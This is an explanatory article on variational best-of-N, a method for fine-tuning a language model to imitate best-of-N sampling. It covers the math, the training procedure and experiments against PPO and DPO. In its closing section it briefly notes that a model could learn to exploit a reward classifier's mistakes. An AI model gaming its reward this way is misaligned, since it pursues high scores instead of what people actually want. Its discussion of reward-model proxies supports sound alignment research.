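# Variational Best-of-N (vBoN): fine-tuning a language model to imitate best-of-N sampling

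## Best-of-N sampling and the distribution to be imitated

Variational best-of-N (vBoN) is a method for fine-tuning a language model so that a single response from it is about as good as the best of several responses from the original model. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. vBoN imitates best-of-N sampling, an older and simpler procedure that draws N responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling gives good answers, but it has to generate N responses for every answer a user sees.

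Training a model to imitate this procedure requires knowing how likely the procedure is to return each possible response. The calculation needs only elementary probability and some standard terms.

### Reference model, reward model and KL divergence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and sampling means drawing a response according to those probabilities. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then on examples of the task they care about, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The outcome of that step is the reference model, written π_ref, and π_ref(y) is the probability it gives to response y. (The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas leave it out.)

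A reference model may still write things that people dislike. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings. A reward model takes a response y and returns a number r(y), which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. For summarization, annotators might see a document with two candidate summaries and pick one, and the reward model learns to predict the pick. Some rewards need no human data, such as a sentiment classifier's output or the result of running code. A learned reward is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert stresses, so developers need a way to limit the optimization.

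The standard check is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order of the two distributions matters because the average is over samples from p. A response that p often gives and q almost never gives adds a lot to the divergence, while a response that p never gives adds nothing. A low KL divergence from the reference model is only a rough sign that the new model has kept the old one's abilities. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large changes in response length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

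Putting reward and penalty together gives the KL-constrained RL objective, which the trained model π should make as large as possible:

J(π) = (average of r(y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for maximizing this objective, samples responses from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the model in small steps toward the ones that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

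The objective has a known optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective and rearrange: J(π) equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), and that is largest when the last divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. In words, the best model under this objective is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

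Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimum assigns them probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Doubling all the rewards changes these probabilities to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The rewards still rank the responses the same way, so the optimum depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

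Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since it sums over every possible string. Amini and colleagues note that one can crudely approximate sampling from π* by drawing many responses from the reference model and keeping only those with high rewards. This heuristic motivates best-of-N.

### The procedure and its cost

Best-of-N draws N independent responses from the reference model π_ref and returns the one with the highest reward. It changes no parameters and only requires sampling responses and scoring them. At N = 1 it is the same as sampling from π_ref, and increasing N raises the expected reward.

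Best-of-N sampling can work surprisingly well. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. Even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the model's answers.

The drawback of best-of-N sampling is that each answer takes N generations and N calls to the reward model. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the work, so the same machines can serve only 1/N as many answers. Fine-tuning a model to imitate best-of-N moves the extra computation into training, after which each answer needs only one sample. As N becomes very large, the top-scoring response is also increasingly likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

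Researchers compare best-of-N with trained models by KL divergence from the reference model and by either average reward or win rate. The win rate is how often a model's response scores higher than a reference response to the same prompt, and theoretical work usually counts a tie as half a win. Researchers run each method at several settings, such as different values of N or β, and plot each run as a point. The runs that no other run beats on both measures form the Pareto front.

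### Deriving the BoN distribution

Let π_bon(y) be the probability that best-of-N returns response y. We assume for now that the reward is one-to-one, so no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y), the reward quantile of y, be the probability that a sample from the reference model scores strictly below y. A response with F(y) = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the reference model's samples.

A single draw scores at most r(y) if it scores below r(y), which has probability F(y), or if it is y itself, which has probability π_ref(y). These are the only cases because no other response has the same reward as y. The draws are independent, so the probability that all N score at most r(y) is (F(y) + π_ref(y))^N, and the probability that all N score strictly below r(y) is F(y)^N.

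Best-of-N returns y exactly when nothing in the batch beats y and y is in the batch. That is the event that all draws score at most r(y), with the cases removed in which all of them score below it. Subtracting gives the BoN distribution:

π_bon(y) = (F(y) + π_ref(y))^N − F(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, obtained the same formula with a picture that may be easier to remember. The responses are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, worst first, each taking up a length equal to its reference probability. A draw from the model is then a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-N picks the rightmost of N such points. The rightmost point lies below a position t with probability t^N. Response y occupies the segment from F(y) to F(y) + π_ref(y), so best-of-N picks it with probability (F(y) + π_ref(y))^N − F(y)^N.

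For the three-response example with N = 4, the formula gives these values:

| Response | π_ref | F | π_bon for N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (lowest reward) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5⁴ − 0 = 0.0625 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.3471 |
| c (highest reward) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904 |

Best-of-4 returns a only if all four draws are a, and it returns c whenever at least one draw is c. As a result, the most common response under the reference model is the least common under best-of-4. Doubling the rewards shifted the KL-constrained optimum a lot, but it doesn't change the best-of-4 distribution, because F depends only on how the responses rank.

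Amini and colleagues break ties between responses with equal rewards using a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. They redefine F(y) as the probability that a draw comes before y when responses are ordered by reward and then by this tie-break, and the derivation is otherwise unchanged. The tie-break matters little for a neural reward model with finely graded scores, but it matters more for a pass/fail reward, where huge numbers of responses tie. With a fixed order, best-of-N selects the passing sample that comes last in that order, whereas the choice made by a program that keeps the first passing response it draws does not depend on the order.

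A simpler form holds for long responses. Expanding the power in the formula gives a sum of N terms, one for each number of times y could turn up in the batch. The term for y turning up exactly once, with every other draw scoring below it, is

N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y)

and when any single response is very unlikely, the remaining terms are negligible. Take a response with reference probability one in a million, F = 0.9 and N = 4. The single-appearance term is about 2.9 in a million, and the term for two appearances is smaller by a factor of several hundred thousand. In the three-response example, by contrast, the approximation is useless: it gives 0, 0.15 and 0.41, which do not even sum to one, because four draws from three options always contain a repeat. Gui and colleagues start from the simpler form, treating responses as a continuum, and argue that the vast number of possible responses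 makes this a mild assumption.

Best-of-N multiplies the reference probability of each response by N · F^(N−1), a factor that depends only on the response's rank and never exceeds N. With N = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely, a median response becomes half as likely, and a response at about the 63rd percentile keeps its original probability.

### How far best-of-N moves, and how often it wins

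In the three-response example the KL divergence of the BoN distribution from the reference model is about 0.56 nats. The literature has a standard formula for this quantity:

log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 4 the formula gives 0.636, which is too high. For several years researchers used the formula as if it were exact. OpenAI's post called it "the exact answer", but the post assumed a distribution in which no single outcome has positive probability, a condition that language models never quite meet. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, in a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

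In their counterexample, a model gives each of two responses with probability one half, and one response has a higher reward than the other. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better response, and its divergence from the reference approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula, however, keeps increasing with N and gives 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

The error is small when repeats within a batch are unlikely. If no response has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 100 and responses no likelier than one in a billion, that is about 0.00002 nats. But when Beirami and colleagues tested prompts with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at N of about 20 for short factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?", which have few plausible answers. The mistake did no great harm to earlier comparisons because it overstated best-of-N's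 distance from the reference model. If it distorted published trade-off curves, it made best-of-N look worse than it was.

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, which limits how far best-of-N can move from the original model. In the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples per answer to reach the same divergence.

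The win rate of best-of-N against the reference model is at most N/(N+1). If we draw N + 1 responses from the reference model, give N of them to best-of-N and keep the last as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins one time in N + 1. Ties lower the win rate. In the three-response example, best-of-4 wins 77.3% of the time against a bound of 80%, because both sides often produce the same response. Beirami and colleagues showed that the shortfall is at most (N−1)δ/2, so the win rate nearly reaches the bound for long responses. It equals the bound only if two draws can never tie, which is true of a continuum of responses but only approximately true of text.

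### Why it is a good target

Cheap imitation is worthwhile only if the thing imitated is good. The clearest argument that it is comes from Gui and colleagues, who looked for the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each level of KL divergence. When ties are negligible, a model's win rate against the reference is just the average of F over its responses. Maximizing win rate under a KL penalty is therefore the KL-constrained RL problem with F(y) in place of the reward, and its solution is the reference model reweighted by exp(c · F(y)), where a larger c allows more divergence. Best-of-N reweights by N · F^(N−1) instead. The two functions differ, yet their win rates almost coincide, as the formulas in the paper show:

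| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The gap is largest at N = 2, where it is still below one percentage point. This strongly supports best-of-N as a target if the goal is a high win rate. Gui and colleagues argue that this is usually the right goal when the reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, since comparisons determine only the order of responses and leave the scale of the rewards arbitrary. The argument does not apply when rewards have a meaningful scale and a narrow win should count for less than a wide one. It is also not a reason to prefer best-of-N over the exponential reweighting by F, which performs very slightly better.

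For average reward, the relevant comparison is instead with the KL-constrained optimum π*, which the BoN distribution generally does not equal. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two converge in a simplified setting, where the model draws every token (a word or piece of a word) independently and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If responses have m tokens, the permitted divergence is δ nats per token, and N = exp(mδ), then the KL divergence of the BoN distribution from π*, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

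Real text violates both assumptions, and the required N is very large, about 22,000 samples for a 1,000-token response at 0.01 nats per token. The convergence is also per token, so the total divergence may keep growing, though more slowly than the length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removed the least realistic assumption by proving the same limit for models in which each token depends on a fixed window of earlier ones, but the reward must still break down into local pieces.

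They also showed that, for a single draw from a continuum of responses, the two distributions coincide exactly only if the reward equals a constant plus β(N−1) · log F(y). There is no particular reason to expect a trained reward model to have this form, but near-agreement seems to be much more common. In numerical trials with randomly generated models and rewards, Yang and colleagues found that the divergence between best-of-N and π* stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000, as long as there were more than 1,000 possible outcomes. With fewer than ten outcomes, it could be much larger, though still under 0.5 nats. Beirami and colleagues give a three-outcome example in which best-of-N and the optimum for win rate can be very different distributions but still offer almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

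All of these results evaluate best-of-N with the same reward used for selection. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow the reward model to be wrong about some comparisons. Earlier theory had found best-of-N suboptimal in that situation when measured by average true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that, when measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the best worst-case guarantee of any method that can only sample from the reference model and query the reward model.

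## Setting up the training objective and running it

Training needs a measure of how far the current model, written π_θ, is from the BoN distribution π_bon. (θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.) Amini and colleagues use the KL divergence. Because its value depends on the order of the two distributions, they had to choose between two versions:

forward KL: KL(π_bon ‖ π_θ) = average of log π_bon(y) − log π_θ(y) over best-of-N samples

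reverse KL: KL(π_θ ‖ π_bon) = average of log π_θ(y) − log π_bon(y) over the model's own samples

A model that could match π_bon perfectly would learn the same distribution whether it minimized forward or reverse KL. Real models match it imperfectly, so the choice of divergence determines which errors are penalized most. In the three-response example with N = 4, a model that always answers c has a reverse KL of 0.53 nats, lower than the untrained reference model's 0.78. But its forward KL is infinite, because best-of-4 sometimes returns a or b and the model never does.

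Reverse KL therefore only lightly penalizes a model that covers just some of the good responses. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), who developed a similar method at Google DeepMind at about the same time, warn in *BOND* that reverse KL can make a model's output collapse to a narrow range.

Minimizing forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs, and each training example requires N generations. Reverse KL requires only one generation per example, because the samples come from the model being trained. The model's own log-probability of a response is available without extra computation, and log π_bon(y) can be computed from the formula in the previous section once F(y) is known. Training is more complicated, however, because every update changes the distribution that the average is taken over, so vBoN uses reinforcement learning rather than ordinary supervised training.

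The word "variational" comes from variational inference, a statistical method for approximating a distribution that has a known formula but is impractical to sample from. The method replaces that distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, usually measured by reverse KL. In vBoN, the distribution to approximate is π_bon, and the simpler family is the set of language models that produce an answer in a single pass. Amini and colleagues compare the method to mean-field variational inference. The comparison is loose, because mean-field methods treat the parts of a distribution as independent, while a language model makes each token depend on the earlier ones.

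### The objective and its lower bound

The vBoN objective is the negative of the reverse KL, which training makes as large as possible:

J_vBoN(θ) = −KL(π_θ ‖ π_bon) = (average of log π_bon(y) over responses from π_θ) + H(π_θ)

Here H(π_θ) is the model's entropy, the average of −log π_θ(y), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Without the entropy term, the objective would be highest for a model that always gives the response best-of-N returns most often.

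A simpler expression makes the objective easier to understand. Written out, the expansion of π_bon from the previous section is

π_bon(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y) + … + π_ref(y)^N

No term is negative, so keeping only the first one can only make the total smaller. Dropping the factor N makes it smaller again and leaves F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y). Taking logs, averaging over the model's responses and combining log π_ref with the entropy term gives a lower bound on the objective:

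L(θ) = (N−1) · (average of log F(y) over responses from π_θ) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

For long responses the other terms are negligible, so the bound differs from the full objective by little more than log N, a constant that doesn't affect which model is best. Amini and colleagues found that models trained on L performed very similarly to those trained on the full objective. They also derived a second bound and proved that it is never tighter than L.

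The three-response example shows that the model that maximizes the bound L can differ from best-of-N when responses are short. That model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · F^(N−1). With N = 4, this is 0 for a, 0.3 × 0.5³ = 0.0375 for b and 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024 for c, which become 0, 0.268 and 0.732 after rescaling to sum to one. Best-of-4 gives 0.0625, 0.347 and 0.590. The model gives response a zero probability because F(a) = 0, and the two distributions differ only because each response is so probable.

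Sessa and colleagues also count ties, so their quantile is F(y) + π_ref(y), the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than y. They add a correction term that makes the result exactly equal to the BoN distribution. The correction played no significant role in their experiments, but it matters in the toy example, where the probabilities without it would be 0.150, 0.369 and 0.481. These are off in the opposite direction from those given by L.

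### N as the strength of the penalty

Dividing L by N − 1 doesn't change which model maximizes it, and it gives

(average of log F(y)) − [1/(N−1)] · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

This is the KL-constrained RL objective with log F(y) in place of the reward and β = 1/(N−1). N therefore sets how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to π_ref. At N = 1, the reward term in L vanishes and the best model is π_ref. As N grows, the penalty weakens, and in the limit the model produces only the highest-scoring response.

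| N | Equivalent β |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0101 |

Amini and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their summarization experiment and describe this as equivalent to N = 100, but their formula, N = 1/β + 1, gives N = 21. If the formula is right, the model was trained toward a considerably milder target than best-of-100.

Sessa and colleagues point out that using log F in the objective pushes a model to avoid bad responses more than to seek excellent ones. A response at the reference model's first percentile gets log F = −4.6, a median response gets −0.69 and one at the 90th percentile gets −0.11. Moving from the first percentile to the median therefore gains 3.9, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile gains only 0.6. They conjecture that this also makes the model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model, but they don't test it directly.

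Rewards enter both J_vBoN and L only through F, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward, such as cubing it or mapping it into the range from 0 to 1, leaves the objective unchanged, just as it leaves best-of-N unchanged. Under the ordinary objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so developers have to retune β when they switch reward models. In vBoN, N means the same thing whatever the reward scale. This holds even when the scale differs from prompt to prompt, because F compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. The invariance does not correct a reward model that ranks responses wrongly.

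### The training procedure

Computing F(y) exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every response that scores below y, which is impossible for a real language model. Amini and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Training then runs as follows:

1. For each training prompt, draw M responses from π_ref, score them with the reward model and store the scores.
2. Start π_θ as a copy of π_ref.
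3. Take a batch of prompts and draw one response to each from π_θ.
4. Score each new response and look up the estimate of F, which is the fraction of that prompt's stored scores that are lower.
5. Compute the training reward from this estimate and update π_θ with PPO. Return to step 3 with the next batch.

Suppose N = 4 and M = 200, and a new response scores higher than 150 of the 200 stored samples. The estimate of F is 150/200 = 0.75, and (N−1) · log F is 3 × (−0.288) = −0.86. If the response has a log-probability of −48 under the current model and −50 under the reference model, the KL penalty subtracts 2, so the response contributes −2.86 to L.

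N sets the target, and M affects only how accurately training can estimate it. The stored scores don't depend on N, so developers can reuse them for runs with different values of N. Amini and colleagues tried eleven values from 1 to 512 in the sentiment experiment, where the model continued the openings of movie reviews and a classifier scored how positive the results were.

### How many reference samples are enough

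To choose M, Amini and colleagues plotted the estimated F for three prompts, one negative, one neutral and one positive. The curves hardly changed after 200 samples, and for the negative prompt 100 were enough. They also compared estimates from M samples with estimates from 600 samples on all 5,000 training prompts, using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest vertical gap between two estimated curves and rejects the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution if a gap that large would be unlikely by chance.

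| M | Share of prompts where the test rejects | Average gap for those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 4.02% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.14% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0% | – |

The absence of rejections at M = 250 does not show that the estimates are identical, although the paper treats it that way. Both sets of samples come from the same model and prompt, so the null hypothesis is true for every M and any rejection is due to chance. If the sets were independent, a test at the usual 5% level would reject on about 5% of prompts, however large M was. The steady fall to zero suggests that the smaller sets were subsets of the 600 samples, which would make agreement easier.

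A pair can also pass the test despite sizable errors. At M = 250, the test at the 5% level allows a gap of about 0.10. If the true F is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.10, the pair could pass, although log F would be off by 1.6. An error that large is unlikely, but smaller ones are common in the low tail. The typical error in log F is roughly √((1−F)/(F·M)), which for M = 250 is 0.44 at the second percentile, 0.06 at the median and 0.006 at the 99th percentile. The objective multiplies these errors by N − 1, so at N = 100 they become about 44, 6 and 0.6 nats. Sessa and colleagues also note that a larger N makes the target more sensitive to errors in the quantiles.

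The trained models' performance is better evidence of how large M needs to be. Amini and colleagues report that M = 32 was enough for competitive performance, and that collecting those samples took 10 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. Sessa and colleagues found 16 samples per prompt effective in their summarization experiments.

The later paper *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) suggests that the number of reference rewards needed per prompt depends on which responses the model trains on. Its method also stores reference rewards for each prompt, but it fits the model to a fixed set of responses instead of using PPO. When the reference model generated those responses, more reference rewards steadily improved the result. When a stronger model generated them, one to three reference rewards per prompt were enough, because most of the responses ranked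 near the top. A vBoN run begins in the first situation and moves toward the second as the model improves. The comparison is imperfect because the later method uses the quantile itself as the reward, without the log, and so is less sensitive to errors.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The worst failure occurs when none of the M stored samples scores below the new response, because the estimate of F is then zero and its log is minus infinity. This happens with probability (1−F)^M, which is about 19% for a response at the fifth percentile with M = 32. At the start of training, when the model is still identical to the reference, a new response scores below all 32 stored samples one time in 33. With batches of 32 responses, the size used in the summarization experiment, that is about one response per batch. Increasing M to 200 lowers the rate to one response in 201.

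The paper describes the log of the estimated F as a biased but consistent estimator of log F, meaning that it is too low on average but the error shrinks as M grows. Strictly, its average is minus infinity for any finite M, because the estimate of F can be zero. An implementation therefore has to handle zero estimates separately.

Unlike L, which is unbounded below, the full objective stays finite when the estimated F is zero, because the last term of the sum survives and log π_bon becomes N · log π_ref(y). This can still be a very large negative number. For example, with N = 100, M = 32 and a response with log π_ref = −50, log π_bon is about −390 if one stored sample scores lower than the response and −5,000 if none does.

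Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so adding a π_ref of e^(−50) to F usually leaves F unchanged. Computing (F + π_ref)^N − F^N directly then gives zero, even when F is well estimated. Working with the logs of the separate terms avoids this.

At the top of the range, the estimate is coarse. With M = 200 and N = 512, a response that beats 199 of the stored samples gets 511 × log 0.995, or about −2.6, and one that beats all 200 gets 0. A single stored sample thus changes the training reward by 2.6 nats, and all responses above the highest stored sample get the same reward, however good they are. The output of true best-of-512 would beat all 200 stored samples 72% of the time, since the best of 712 draws is in the group of 512 with probability 512/712. For best-of-4, the figure is 2%. A value of M that works well for small N may therefore be too small for large N.

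In the summarization experiment, Amini and colleagues smoothed the estimate by fitting log F with the curve −a · exp(−bx), where x is the reward and a and b are positive. This curve is finite everywhere and keeps rising toward zero, which fixes both problems. Fitting it assumes that the rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape with its longer tail on the high side. If the low tail is longer, the curve penalizes the worst responses too heavily. Smoothing also loses part of the invariance, because adjusting a and b can compensate for a shift or rescaling of the reward but not for an arbitrary increasing transformation.

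Other designs avoid the infinite penalty by changing the reward. The practical version of BOND compares each response with two samples from a slowly updated copy of the model. The response gets a reward of −log 16, about −2.8, if it scores below both samples, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals the log of its quantile, 1/2.

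Matrenok and colleagues use the quantile F itself as the reward, which always lies between 0 and 1. When F is near 1, log F is close to F − 1, so their target still approximates best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. In preliminary experiments, switching to the log slightly reduced their method's performance. The log makes the target exactly best-of-N, but their result suggests it isn't necessarily the best reward to train with.

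### What training costs

At M = 200, the 5,000 prompts require a million reference samples before training starts. Best-of-100 generates 99 more responses per query than a fine-tuned model does, so its extra responses reach a million after about 10,100 queries. With M = 32, the preparation takes 160,000 samples, which best-of-100 matches after about 1,600 queries. When N is small, fine-tuning takes many more queries to save generations overall. Best-of-4 generates only three extra responses per query, so it would need over 330,000 queries to reach a million.

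These figures exclude PPO, which generates and scores responses throughout training and updates the model's parameters. A developer who would otherwise run PPO on the raw reward already needs that computation, so for them vBoN's main addition is collecting the reference samples. Each sample takes comparatively little compute because it involves no parameter updates, and collection can run in parallel across prompts. The stored scores remain valid only for the same prompts, reference model and reward model. Changing the reward model means rescoring the responses, so their text is worth storing too.

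## Judging the trained model against best-of-N, PPO and DPO

Amini and colleagues tested vBoN on two tasks: continuing movie reviews with positive sentiment and summarizing Reddit posts. For the sentiment task, they used a small model but ran every method at many settings and measured KL divergence. For summarization, they used larger models and a separate reward model as judge, but compared vBoN and PPO at a single setting each and reported no KL divergence.

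### Positive movie reviews

The reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. Amini and colleagues used the first two to eight tokens of each of 5,000 reviews as training prompts, and made 512 test prompts from other reviews in the same way. The reward for a continuation was a classifier's estimate of the probability that its sentiment was positive.

The paper compares vBoN with PPO, DPO and BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues' method for imitating best-of-N. Each method ran at 11 or 16 values of N or β, with two or three random seeds per value. The last two columns give each method's share of the Pareto front among the fine-tuned models.

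| Method | Settings | Runs | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vBoN | N from 1 to 512 | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | β from 0.01 to 5 | 33 | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | β from 0.005 to 5 | 32 | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | N from 1 to 512 | 33 | 4% | 7% |

Best-of-N outperformed all of them. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N outputs in another 32 runs, but it moved the model too far from the reference for the reward it gained.

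vBoN had the largest share on both measures, while its closest rival changed from DPO on win rate to PPO on average reward. Amini and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrastive training explains the difference. DPO learns from pairs which response is better but not by how much, and a win rate likewise counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

They also argue that DPO had a slight advantage because it trained on six responses per prompt, while the other methods used only one or two. An advantage over vBoN is doubtful, because vBoN also used the scores of 200 reference samples for every prompt.

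In another 32 runs, at 16 values of β that correspond to N between 1.2 and 201, the lower bound L closely matched the full objective. This is convenient because a developer can use ordinary PPO software with log F as the reward, and N doesn't have to be a whole number.

### What the Pareto shares count

A method's share of the Pareto front depends on how many of its runs are on the front, regardless of how much better they are, so a run that is better by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as one that is better by ten points. The run with the lowest KL divergence is automatically on the front, however little reward it has gained. vBoN at N = 1 has the reference model as its target, so its three runs at that setting had a good chance of being on the front.

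The fronts may also contain few runs. The published percentages, which are rounded, could come from as few as 24 runs for win rate and 30 for average reward. If the win-rate front has 24 runs, vBoN led DPO there by 12 runs to 10.

A method's share of the Pareto front can depend heavily on how training estimates the gradient of the KL penalty. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, three of the same researchers, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), returned to the GPT-2 sentiment task and changed only this estimate. The usual estimate compares the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. Theirs computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of the sampled text, which gives the same average with less noise. They trained 18 models with each estimator, and those trained with the new one made up 76% of the joint Pareto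 front, and 95% of it among models with a KL divergence below 5 nats.

That experiment used ordinary KL-constrained reinforcement learning with an algorithm other than PPO, so the better estimator might help vBoN as much as its rivals. But it shows that methods with the same objective can differ greatly in Pareto share. Noise also affects the measurement of finished models. For one DPO-trained model with a divergence of 6.76 nats, the usual estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats with one sample per test prompt. An error of that size could change which of two similar runs is on the front.

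For best-of-N, Amini and colleagues plotted the upper bounds on KL divergence and win rate that Beirami and colleagues proved, instead of measurements. These bounds can overstate best-of-N's KL divergence, which makes it look worse, and its win rate, which makes it look better, but both errors should be tiny for movie reviews. At N = 512 the bounds are 5.24 nats and 99.8%.

Best-of-N was almost guaranteed to lead on win rate, because Gui and colleagues had shown that hardly any model can do better at the same KL divergence. The distance vBoN fell below best-of-N's curve would therefore be more informative, but the shares don't measure it.

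The result for average reward is more surprising. PPO trains toward the KL-constrained optimum π*, which is the best possible model on that measure, so best-of-N can at most equal it. PPO's models still scored lower than best-of-N, so their training must have fallen short of π*.

By the same reasoning, a better target cannot explain vBoN's lead over PPO on average reward. vBoN may be easier to train. When a prompt is strongly negative, nearly all continuations get a reward close to zero, which gives PPO little training signal, but the quantile F still spreads those continuations between 0 and 1. The lead could also come from PPO's settings, since Amini and colleagues used a software library's defaults, or from chance.

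### Summaries of Reddit posts

The second experiment started from a Pythia-2.8B model that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries from the Reddit TL;DR dataset. A reward model with 2.8 billion parameters supplied the training reward, and a larger one with 6.9 billion scored the results. Training used only posts from two forums about relationships. Half the test posts came from those forums and half from other parts of Reddit, to check whether the methods worked on unfamiliar subjects.

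Amini and colleagues trained vBoN and PPO on 10,000 sampled summaries each. They then generated test summaries at four sampling temperatures, using three random seeds at each. Temperature controls how random the output is. At low temperatures, a model mostly picks the most likely tokens.

Best-of-N had the highest win rates and average rewards at every temperature. vBoN clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was comparable to it at 0.75 and 1. DPO and BoNBoN were competitive only at the two lower temperatures. At the higher ones, their average rewards fell close to or below the reference model's. Most methods did about as well on unfamiliar subjects as on relationship posts. This is encouraging, although the posts all came from one website and called for the same kind of summary.

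The dependence on temperature matters because vBoN's objective describes the distribution the model samples from during training. Training used a temperature of 0.7, and vBoN had no clear lead in the closest test, at 0.75. Its advantage appeared at lower temperatures, where sampling concentrates on the model's most likely outputs. This helps developers who deploy models at those temperatures, but the theory of best-of-N imitation doesn't predict it.

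In one example post, a woman who has been with her boyfriend for three years and lived with him for two asks for ideas for escaping a dull routine. At a temperature of 0.5, the judge gave the reference model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, vBoN's 6.79 and best-of-N's 9.18. The reference model's summary mentions only a rut and a request for advice, while the best-of-N summary covers the relationship, the evenings at home and the question. The ranking was the same at a temperature of 1 but not at the other two. At 0.25, for example, vBoN scored higher than best-of-N (7.39 against 7.14), and PPO scored below the reference model.

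### Did vBoN and PPO face the same penalty?

Amini and colleagues report N = 100 for vBoN and best-of-N and β = 0.05 for PPO, although β = 0.05 corresponds to N = 21. The experiment could therefore have been run in two ways, with different consequences.

The paper lists β = 0.05 for both methods, which suggests that vBoN was in fact trained to imitate best-of-21. In theory, best-of-21 lies 2.1 nats from the reference model and wins 95.5% of comparisons under the training reward, while best-of-100 lies 3.6 nats away and wins 99%. Part of the gap between vBoN and best-of-N would then come from the milder target, not from a failure to imitate it.

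If vBoN used N = 100, PPO's β was about five times the value the formula gives. vBoN's higher rewards at low temperature might then come partly from a weaker penalty.

Even with the same β, the penalty would not have constrained the two methods equally, because vBoN weighs it against log F and PPO weighs it against the raw reward. Suppose that a summary at the 90th percentile scores two points higher than a median one. With β = 0.05, the optimum of PPO's objective multiplies the better summary's probability relative to the median one by e^40. The optimum of L multiplies it by 1.8^20, or about e^12. With rewards on that scale, PPO's target was far more extreme, although 10,000 training samples were probably too few to get near it.

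Without KL measurements, we can't tell which model ended up further from the reference. The results show that this vBoN model beat this PPO model at low temperatures, but not that the vBoN objective was the reason. A fairer test would train models with both methods at many settings and compare those with the same KL divergence, as in the sentiment experiment.

### What the judges could miss

In the sentiment experiment, the same classifier provided the training reward and judged the models. A model that learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would have scored as well as one that wrote better positive reviews. The summarization experiment only partly avoids this problem. Its two reward models differ in size, but both belong to the Pythia family and were trained to rate the same kind of summary, so they probably share some errors.

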